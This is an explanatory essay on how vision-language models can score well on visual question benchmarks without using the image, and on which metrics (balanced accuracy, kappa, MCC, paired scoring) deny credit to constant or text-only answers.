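Some researchers replace the image instead of removing it. A plain black image keeps the input in its usual form, but it also gives the model something to describe. For example, "no" is a true answer to "Is there a fracture?" when the picture is black. A mismatched image, taken from another question, looks like normal input, but its correct answer may differ from the one in the answer key, which still refers to the original image. Noise and blur remove only part of the information.

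### Three ways to be right without looking

A model can score well without the image if the answer key is skewed, if the wording or the options give the answer away, or if general knowledge is enough. Always answering "yes" scores well only because of the skewed answer key. Making "yes" and "no" equally common removes this advantage, but a model can still answer some questions from general knowledge.

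*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of answer options that give away the answer, taken from a set of questions about videos. The question asks where a person is pouring cooking oil, and the options are into the sink, onto the floor, onto the counter and into the wok. Joshi and colleagues give an example of a question that can be answered from general knowledge, which asks how many stages a mosquito goes through as it develops. The question comes with a diagram, but the answer is always four.

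The causes can overlap. One model was given the VQA v2 question "What color is the toilet?" without the image. It replied that most toilets are white, and white was the correct answer. The model was using general knowledge, but a program that had only counted the answers to such questions would probably have given the same answer.

Removing the image measures the combined effect of a skewed answer key, help from the answer options, and general knowledge. Counting the answers and calculating what a constant answer would score is enough to reveal a skewed key. Removing the options, or keeping them and removing the question, shows how much the options help. General knowledge is harder to isolate, but people who have never seen the benchmark can provide a rough estimate by answering without the image, as they did for VQA v1.

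### Two audits that filter out questions

Joshi and colleagues gave their 27 models the text of every question without the image, and removed questions that too many models got right. They removed an open-ended question with many possible answers if even one model got it right. For multiple-choice questions and others with few likely answers, they set a higher limit to allow for lucky guesses. They report that models can answer over 70% of VQA v2 questions without the image.

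That figure is the share of questions that at least one of the 27 models got right, not the accuracy of any one model. If each model had a 5% chance of guessing an answer, independently of the others, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.95²⁷ = 75% of the questions. On a yes/no question, at least one of 27 coin tosses is almost certain to be right. Real models have many biases in common, so their guesses are not independent, but a single model could still score far below 70%. The question-only LSTM that Goyal and colleagues trained on VQA v2 scored 43%.

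Yuan and colleagues reduced the role of luck by averaging 40 responses per question. They gave 23,250 questions without images to five models from different companies, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had each model answer each question eight times. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the benchmark of college-level questions. They removed yes/no questions that the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time and other questions that they answered correctly more than 50% of the time, for a total of 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the set.

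Forty random guesses would rarely be right more than 80% of the time, so the filter keeps yes/no questions on which the models guess at random. It works less well when the models always give the same answer. Suppose 60 of 100 questions have the answer "yes", and all five models say "yes" whenever they have no image. They then score 100% on every "yes" question and 0% on every "no" question, so the filter removes the 60 "yes" questions and keeps the 40 "no" questions. A program that always says "no" would get all 40 right. Real models are less uniform, but anyone who filters yes/no questions this way should count the remaining "yes" and "no" answers.

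Neither audit separates the causes of image-free success. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to general knowledge and to wording or options that reveal the answer, and do not discuss skewed answer keys. Joshi and colleagues do mention uneven frequencies, as in the toilet example, but only as one of three kinds of question, and they do not report how common each kind is.

In a separate experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested models on AI2D with the diagrams present. The models averaged 77.56% when they could choose from the options and 40.53% when they had to write the answer themselves. Part of the difference is due to lucky guesses, and part may be because writing an exact answer is harder than recognising it. The options therefore probably also explain some of the 66.7% that models scored on AI2D without the diagrams.

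### Better models guess better

A test that once required the image may stop requiring it. The creators of VideoMME, a benchmark of questions about videos, removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Zhang and colleagues repeated that check with newer models on VideoMME and two other video benchmarks. This table shows accuracy without the video:

| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
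|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

These scores include lucky guesses. If Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer a share k of the VideoMME questions from the text and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be k + 0.25(1 − k). Setting this to 0.582 gives k = 0.44, so the text was enough for about 44% of the questions rather than 58%.

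Without the video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 5 points higher on VideoMME than its predecessor. Zhang and colleagues compared scores with and without the video and found that newer or larger models had improved mainly in their text-only scores, while the amount the video added often stayed the same or shrank. A skewed answer key is unlikely to explain this, because the key did not change between models. More general knowledge and better elimination of implausible options are more likely reasons.

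### The same images with different questions

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images and their original questions from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. Three drew on the original question or on simpler sub-questions. For the fourth, Gemini received only the image, so that no wording from an existing benchmark could carry over.

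In a test of six open models, none scored above 9.4% on any set of questions without the images. Removing the images lowered accuracy on the original questions by 34 to 61 percentage points, with Qwen3.5-9B falling from 69.3% to 8.7%. On the new questions, the average drop was 16 to 45 points, depending on the model.

Singla and colleagues conclude that these questions cannot be answered from text alone. But some of the original questions came from AI2D, on which the models tested by Yuan and colleagues averaged 66.7% without the diagrams. The two teams used different models and may have presented the questions differently. The models may also have declined to guess. On a set of only yes/no questions, 9% would be far below chance, so a very low score can mean that a model did not guess. The test shows that these six models needed the images to answer as they did, but not that a model that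 always guessed would score poorly.

The size of the drop also depends on how well a model answers with the image. Phi-4 Multimodal lost 44.6 points on the original questions but only 7.0 on the questions written from the image alone. It scored just 10.0% on the latter with the image, so it could lose at most 10 points, and the smaller drop does not mean those questions depended less on the image.

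The same caution applies to a comparison by Joshi and colleagues, who found that the image added 60.2 points on counting questions but only 13.0 on mathematics. They take the small gain in mathematics as a sign that models rely on text. The gain may also be small because the questions are hard, since the best model scored only 43.4% on mathematics in their final test.

### Yes/no questions that need the picture

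Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, report yes/no questions separately, which makes the result easier to compare with chance. Their benchmark, PoVisLE, has 2,366 hand-written questions about Polish culture and language. Each score below is accuracy with the image, followed by accuracy without it:

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
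| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 83.9 → 54.2 | 65.9 → 29.1 | 64.5 → 12.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 80.5 → 54.1 | 64.1 → 24.1 | 55.7 → 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7 → 52.2 | 62.5 → 24.0 | 56.6 → 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.5 → 48.3 | 61.3 → 4.4 | 54.9 → 1.0 |
| Random answers | 50.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

(A multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks the right option however the options are rotated, which is why random answers score so low.)

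The yes/no scores without the image are close to 50%, partly because Kołos and colleagues tested the questions on models without the images while writing the benchmark, and rewrote or removed those the models could answer. Even so, three of the four models in the table correctly answered about a quarter or more of the multiple-choice questions meant to require the image, far above the 0.4% expected from random answers, so some options or wordings still revealed the answer.

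The 50% baseline is for random answers, but always answering "yes" could score higher if the answer key were skewed toward "yes". A yes/no score of 54% without the image therefore doesn't prove that the key is balanced.

Kołos and colleagues also removed the question and kept the image. Yes/no accuracy again fell to around 50%, as expected without the question. In multiple choice, six model configurations still scored between 39.5% and 56.0%, because the models could often match an option to the image. Removing the image would not reveal this weakness, because the models are using the image to choose an answer without relying on the question.

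### Medical answers that stay the same

In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLMs on yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019, the three datasets that Byun and colleagues had pooled. They asked each question with its real image, with no image, with a black image, and with a random medical image from the same dataset.

The table averages the results over the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Confidence is the probability the model gave to the answer it preferred, "yes" or "no". The last column is calculated from the yes rates.

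| Input | Accuracy | Confidence | Yes rate | Same answer as with real image | Same answer expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 0.762 | 0.871 | 0.487 | – | – |
| No image | 0.544 | 0.790 | 0.496 | 0.604 | 0.500 |
| Black image | 0.540 | 0.794 | 0.304 | 0.573 | 0.505 |
| Random image | 0.560 | 0.901 | 0.294 | 0.619 | 0.505 |

Accuracy fell to close to one half, but confidence never dropped below 0.79, and about 60% of the answers stayed the same. Wu and colleagues call the worst cases "stable wrongness", where a model confidently repeats a wrong answer even after losing the evidence.

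An unchanged answer is weak evidence of a shortcut, though, because there are only two answers to choose from. Let a be the yes rate with the real image and b the yes rate with the altered input. If the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on a share of questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Without an image, the agreement expected by chance is 0.487 × 0.496 + 0.513 × 0.504 = 0.500, so the observed agreement of 0.604 is only about 10 points above chance. The gap is about 7 points for black images and 11 for random ones.

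These are estimates, because the yes rates are averages and individual models may differ. The error is probably small if each model said "yes" to about half the questions with the real images, because the formula gives 0.5 for any b when a is 0.5.

The published averages also show whether wrong answers were more likely than right ones to stay the same. Let r be the share of questions that a model gets right both with and without the image, and w the share it gets wrong both times. Then

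r + w = 0.604

r − w = 0.762 + 0.544 − 1 = 0.306

so r is 0.455 and w is 0.149. With the real images, the models were right on 0.762 of the questions and wrong on 0.238. About 60% of the right answers (0.455 / 0.762) and 63% of the wrong ones (0.149 / 0.238) therefore survived the removal of the image. The same calculation gives about 57% for both with black images, and about 62% for both with random images.

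Knowing that an answer is unchanged thus barely helps predict whether it was wrong. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they used unchanged answers alone to predict errors, which gave an AUROC of 0.538. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, and 0.5 is chance.

Changes in probability were more useful. A model's answer can be "yes" both times while its probability drops from nearly certain to almost undecided. The shift in balance between "yes" and "no" reached an AUROC of 0.711, and a combination of several such measures reached 0.736. Methods that count an answer as reliable if it stays the same across repeated questions about the same image reached 0.586 at best. Wu and colleagues trained a small statistical model to produce the combined score, using answers already marked right or wrong, so a hospital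 would need marked examples before it could use the method.

High confidence with a random image can also be justified. If the question asks about a lung tumour and the new image shows a healthy knee, a confident "no" is correct for that image. This may partly explain why the yes rate fell to 0.294 and confidence rose above its level with the real images. Wu and colleagues warn that black, blurred and random images can introduce their own cues.

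Without an image, the models answered "yes" to about half the questions on average, so these results do not show a general tendency to answer "yes".

### Familiar objects with one detail changed

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when the image contradicts the usual answer, which removing the image cannot show. They altered familiar things by giving animals an extra leg, adding a stripe to the Adidas logo, changing the number of stars or stripes on flags, and removing pieces from chessboards. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

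The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The right answer was "yes" for every original image and "no" for every altered one. The models scored 100% on the originals and 25.11% on the altered images, where they wrongly answered "yes" about three quarters of the time. With the two groups weighted equally, they averaged 62.6%, while always answering "yes" would score 50%.

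The models' general knowledge is the most likely explanation for most of the errors. Their yes rate was high here, but a general preference for "yes" cannot be the main cause, because the same models also gave the familiar number on counting questions, where "yes" was not an option. They also cannot have learned this habit from the benchmark's answer key, since the familiar answer is wrong for nearly all the altered images.

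Some of the missing information was available inside the models. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of VLMs' vision components, and it recognised the altered leg counts with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the background from the altered images raised the five models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, perhaps because the subject became harder to recognise, which made the models less likely to give the familiar answer.

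A pattern in the rest of the picture can bias a model's answer, just as general knowledge from training can. Vo and colleagues tested models on grids of dots or tally marks that followed a regular pattern except in one cell. They had made up the patterns, so the models could not have learned them in training. Accuracy on the odd cell was only 22.44%, and 43.45% of the answers gave the number that would have continued the pattern.

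Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which also date from 2025. It is unclear how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. The 2025 models had room to improve, as models trained specifically to count averaged 36.02%, and people working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%.

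## Which scores give a constant answer no credit?

Ordinary accuracy rewards a program for always giving the most common answer. Balanced accuracy, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation score such a program at chance level, however uneven the distribution of answers is, and paired scoring gives it zero. Most of these scores still reward a program that reads the question and ignores the image.

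### Two programs on the same test

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and "yes" is correct for 72 of them, about the same share as in RadImageNet-VQA's questions about abnormality. One program always answers "yes". The other is a model that gets 70% of the "yes" questions and 70% of the "no" questions right. (The model's counts are averages, so they are not whole numbers.)

| | Constant "yes" | Model |
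|---|---|---|
| "Yes" questions answered "yes" (TP) | 72 | 50.4 |
| "Yes" questions answered "no" (FN) | 0 | 21.6 |
| "No" questions answered "yes" (FP) | 28 | 8.4 |
| "No" questions answered "no" (TN) | 0 | 19.6 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of question, which medical papers call sensitivity and specificity:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

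The constant answer gets (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, and the model gets 70%.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed accuracy, p_o, with the accuracy p_e that a program would get by giving the same numbers of "yes" and "no" answers at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Always answering "yes" gives an observed agreement (p_o) and an expected chance agreement (p_e) of 0.72, so kappa is 0. The model answers "yes" to 58.8% of the questions and has a p_o of 0.700. Its p_e is 0.588 × 0.72 + 0.412 × 0.28 = 0.539, so its kappa is (0.700 − 0.539) / (1 − 0.539) = 0.35.

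The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the program's answers and the answer key, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the model, this is 806.4 / 2,210 = 0.36. For a constant answer, it is 0/0, because answers that never vary cannot correlate with anything, and the score is set to 0 by convention.

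| Score | Constant "yes" | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.36 |

Only accuracy puts the constant answer first. (So would F1, at 0.84 against 0.77.)

Subtracting a random guesser's score can still leave a constant answer ahead of a model. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses chance-adjusted accuracy, (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where a is the accuracy and K is the number of options. With two options, the constant answer's 72% accuracy becomes 0.44 and the model's 70% becomes 0.40, so the constant answer still ranks higher. Kappa avoids this because it takes into account how often each answer is correct.

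Accuracy can also hide a model's advantage over a constant answer. Always answering "yes" scores 62.8% on *BinaryVQA* (4,897 of 7,800 questions), and an early VQA model scored 62.5%. On subsets with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the model still scored 62.4%, while a constant answer scores 50%. Averaging accuracy over many such subsets estimates balanced accuracy, which one can also calculate directly.

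Kappa and MCC depend on how common each answer is, but balanced accuracy does not. With 70% of each kind of question still answered correctly, the model's kappa and MCC would both be 0.40 if "yes" were correct for 50 of the 100 questions, but 0.11 and 0.19 if it were correct for 95. Kappa and MCC are therefore hard to compare across tests. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests whether systems decline questions they cannot answer, averages MCC over two sets of questions.

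### Twelve question types and five averages

TDIUC has 1,618 different answers, so Kafle and Kanan needed scores that also work beyond yes/no questions. They sorted the questions into 12 types by task. "Absurd" questions ask about something not in the picture, and the correct answer is always "does not apply". The last two columns show the scores for always answering "yes" on each type.

| Question type | Questions | Different answers | Accuracy | Accuracy with every answer weighted equally |
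|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 657,134 | 2 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Absurd | 366,654 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 195,564 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting | 164,762 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Object recognition | 93,555 | 385 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene | 66,706 | 83 | 26.90 | 2.08 |
| Position | 38,326 | 1,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | 31,644 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Other attributes | 28,676 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity | 8,530 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
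| Sentiment | 2,095 | 54 | 44.64 | 4.00 |
| Use of objects | 521 | 187 | 11.70 | 1.22 |

Always answering "yes" scores 21.14% under simple accuracy, which counts every question equally. Nearly all of that score comes from object-presence questions, which make up 40% of the dataset.

Mean-per-type accuracy (MPT) is the average of the 12 type scores. Always answering "yes" scores zero on eight types, so its MPT is (50.00 + 26.90 + 44.64 + 11.70) / 12 = 11.10%.

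The normalised version (N-MPT) also gives every answer within a type the same weight. It averages the accuracy on questions whose answer is "couch", the accuracy on those whose answer is "chair", and so on. For a type with two answers, this average is the same as balanced accuracy. If a type has k different answers in the test set, always giving one of them scores 1/k, so the 2.08% for scenes implies 48 answers. Kafle and Kanan report an N-MPT of 4.87% for constant "yes", but the 12 scores they print average 4.78%, so 4.87 may be a typo for 4.78.

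Both averages also have a harmonic version, which divides the number of types by the sum of 1/score. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest scores. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 18. A zero on any type makes the harmonic mean zero. Always answering "yes" gets a zero on at least one type, so it scores 0 on both harmonic versions.

| System | Simple accuracy | MPT | Harmonic MPT | N-MPT | Harmonic N-MPT |
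|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant "yes" | 21.14 | 11.10 | 0 | 4.87 | 0 |
| Most common answer per type | 51.15 | 31.11 | 17.53 | 15.63 | 0.83 |
| Question only | 62.74 | 39.31 | 25.93 | 21.46 | 8.42 |
| MLP | 81.07 | 60.87 | 42.80 | 31.36 | 9.46 |
| MCB without attention | 79.20 | 65.75 | 58.03 | 39.81 | 24.77 |
| MCB with attention | 81.86 | 67.90 | 60.47 | 42.24 | 27.28 |
| RAU | 84.26 | 67.81 | 59.00 | 41.04 | 23.99 |

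The MLP, a plain four-layer network, beats MCB without attention on simple accuracy but loses on the other four scores. Its lead comes from absurd questions, on which it scored 95.96% and MCB 83.44%. These make up 22% of the dataset, so the difference adds about 2.8 points to its simple accuracy, more than its overall lead of 1.9. The question-only classifier scored even higher on absurd questions, at 96.71%. But when the same questions were about something that was in the picture, it got only 6.77% right, so it had mostly learned to answer "does not apply".

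Weighting answers equally lowers the score of MCB with attention on object recognition from 85.54% to 23.22%. The 25 most common answers cover over 80% of these questions, and the test set has about 213 different answers, judging from the published scores. A model that got the 25 common answers right and all the others wrong would score over 80% on accuracy but only about 12% (25/213) with equal weights. On sport questions, which have only 12 answers, MCB's score falls less, from 92.77% to 75.38%.

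The arithmetic means, MPT and N-MPT, still give a constant answer some credit, and "yes" is not always the highest-scoring one. A program that always answered "does not apply" would get every absurd question right and score 100/12 = 8.3% on both, which is more than constant "yes" scores on N-MPT.

### Credit only for complete pairs

Paired scoring, as in the cartoon scenes with flipped answers, gives credit only if both answers in a pair are right. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". It reports the share of questions answered correctly (accuracy) and the share of images with both answers right (accuracy+).

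Suppose a program ignores its input and says "yes" with probability q. It gets the "yes" question right with probability q and the "no" question right with probability 1 − q, so it gets both right with probability

q × (1 − q)

This is 0 for a constant answer (q = 1 or q = 0) and reaches its maximum of 25% for a coin toss (q = 0.5). A program that says "yes" nine times out of ten gets 9%.

MME's headline score still gives a constant answer some credit, because it adds the two percentages. Each subtask is worth up to 200 points. A constant answer gets 50 + 0, and a coin toss gets 50 + 25. Always answering "yes" therefore scores 500 out of 2,000 across the ten perception subtasks. The best of the 30 models in Fu and colleagues' comparison scored 1,622.

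The two questions in an MME pair share an image but are worded differently, and the wording can reveal the answers, as with the questions about paintings and furniture. VQA v2 avoids this by pairing one question with two images.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of grouping. It has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, 181 of them edited by experts, for example by changing the numbers in a chart or reversing a sequence of frames. Question-pair accuracy gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of an image. Figure accuracy gives credit for an image only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

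| System | Single questions | Same question, all versions | Same image, all questions | Yes rate minus share of "yes" answers | Errors where the model said "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 46.0 | 15.6 | 18.2 | +8 | 57% |
| GPT-4V | 65.3 | 28.8 | 39.9 | +6 | 58% |
| Claude 3 | 56.9 | 21.8 | 28.6 | +6 | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.9 | 10.6 | 24.9 | +26 | 75% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 36.9 | 7.7 | 8.7 | −2 | 48% |

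Random answers score less than 25% on the grouped measures because many groups have more than two questions. The chance of guessing all n questions in a group correctly is 1/2ⁿ, and the 1,129 questions form 455 groups of the same question, or about 2.5 per group. A constant answer can score above zero on figure accuracy, since all the questions about an image may have the same answer.

LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better than random on single questions but worse than random on the paired score, which looks at the same question across versions. Guan and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to answer "yes". Gemini Pro Vision did even worse without favouring "yes", so a low paired score alone does not establish a yes-bias. The scoring counts unclear answers as wrong when there is an image, which may have lowered Gemini Pro Vision's scores. All these models are from 2023 or early 2024.

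Some newer tests use groups of four, as NaturalBench does. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on single questions, on pairs and on whole groups.

Paired scores also depend on whether a model's errors fall in the same pairs, while balanced accuracy does not. The model in the worked example gets 70% of each kind of question right. If its questions came in pairs, it could get both right in anywhere from 40% of pairs (if no errors fell in the same pair) to 70% (if they all did). If the errors were independent, the figure would be 49%.

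Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, report that LLaVA-1.5-7B got 54.67% of single questions right on MMVP, a test of fine visual detail, but only 18.67% of pairs. Coin tosses would average 50% on single questions and 25% on pairs.

### What these scores cost

Giving rare cases more weight makes the average noisier. TDIUC has only 521 questions about the use of objects, and the published scores are consistent with 171 of them being in the test set. One of these questions counts as much towards MPT as more than a thousand object-presence questions. MCB with attention beats RAU on MPT by less than 0.1 points, so two more correct answers about the use of objects would have put RAU ahead. N-MPT is even more sensitive, because those 171 questions have 82 different answers, or about two questions per answer.

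A score with equal weights may also not reflect what users need. Kafle and Kanan argue that balancing the questions, beyond simple cases such as object presence, "undermines the natural statistics of the real-world". They prefer to change the score instead of the data, but a score with equal weights doesn't reflect those statistics either. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 scans, of which 20 are abnormal, with a model that correctly classifies 70% of the abnormal scans and 70% of the normal ones. The model finds 14 of the abnormal scans and wrongly flags 294 normal ones, so its balanced accuracy is 70% even though fewer than 5% of its warnings are correct.

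Accuracy on a test matches accuracy in use only if "yes" is equally common in both. If a test reports accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions separately, readers can weight the two by how common each answer is in their own use.

Labelling errors lower paired scores more than single-question scores. If one label in a pair is wrong, a model that answers both questions correctly gets no credit for either. At the error rates that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE's adversarial test (9.3% for "yes" labels and 2.2% for "no" labels), a perfect model would score 94.3% on single questions and 0.907 × 0.978 = 88.7% on pairs. Pairing also adds noise because it leaves fewer units to average over.

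### What a results table should report

For yes/no questions, reporting four other figures alongside accuracy would prevent most misreadings: the score from always giving the most common answer, the model's accuracy on each kind of question, how often it answers "yes", and its score without the images.

Nguyen and colleagues' results on POPE show why the yes rate matters. Their method gives a model emotionally worded feedback and asks it to reconsider its answer. On the adversarial test, this raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 50.80% to 80.43% and its F1 from 3.40% to 76.17%. The starting scores imply that the model had said "yes" to only about 28 of 3,000 questions. They describe this as collapsed behaviour that their method repairs. But Jayakumar and Thilak measured an F1 of at least 0.85 for a Qwen2-VL model on POPE, so much of the gain may come from fixing an unusual setup.

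Readers can work out the accuracy on each kind of question if they know the overall accuracy a, the yes rate y and the share p of questions whose answer is "yes":

accuracy on "yes" questions = (a + y − (1 − p)) / 2p

Chan and colleagues report all three figures for LLaVA-1.5. The HallusionBench figures imply that the model answered about 92% of the "yes" questions and 12% of the "no" questions correctly. This gives a balanced accuracy of about 52%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 45.6%.

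The yes rate cannot replace the separate accuracies. The model in the worked example is equally accurate on both kinds of question, yet it answers "yes" to 58.8% of the questions, although "yes" is correct for 72%. This difference makes it seem to lean towards "no", but it arises because there are more "yes" questions for the model to get wrong.

A score without images is also hard to interpret without the scores for constant answers. In *BinaryVQA*, a model called OFA scored 75% with the images and 36.4% when every image was black. Always answering "no" would score 37.2%, so OFA probably said "no" to almost everything when the images were black. It would have scored much higher on a test where most of the correct answers were "no". The paper instead takes the 36.4%, which is well below 50%, as a sign that the model needs the image.

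In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three of the five multimodal models then answered "no" every time they were asked whether a finding was present, unless they declined to answer.

Testing models without images is becoming common. *MMSI-Bench* (2025) reports GPT-4o's score without images alongside scores for random guessing and humans. *HumanVQA* (2026) retested every model on all 960 questions without the image, and accuracy fell from 57–94% to 49–60%. It also separately analysed the questions each model got wrong without the image.

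Lotfinia and colleagues come close to reporting everything on the list. They include both constant answers and two language models that receive only the question, and they give yes rates, though their main table combines the two separate accuracies into balanced accuracy. These are some of their results on 2,548 yes/no questions:

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, questions that need the image |
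|---|---|---|
| Constant "yes" | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Constant "no" | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Its accuracy was 59.7% on the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, and only its balanced accuracy of 50.0% showed that it did no better than chance. In one block of 452 questions, every finding was present, so a model's accuracy there was the share of questions it answered "yes". The text-only model scored 91.8% on that block, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B.

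Even balanced accuracy can give credit for a shortcut when a test mixes different types of question. "Yes" is correct for 59.5% of the questions about findings. The other 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray, and "yes" is correct for only 17.2% of those. A program that ignored the X-rays and answered "yes" to the first type and "no" to the second would score 65.9% overall, slightly more than Qwen3-VL-32B.

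The questions that need the image appear to be 1,400 about findings and the 576 about sentences with errors. On these, the program's balanced accuracy would be 71.7%, higher than that of any model in the table. The models had no access to these frequencies, so this shortcut probably contributed little to their scores. On the questions about findings alone, the program always answers "yes" and its balanced accuracy drops to 50%, so balanced accuracy should be calculated separately for each type of question.
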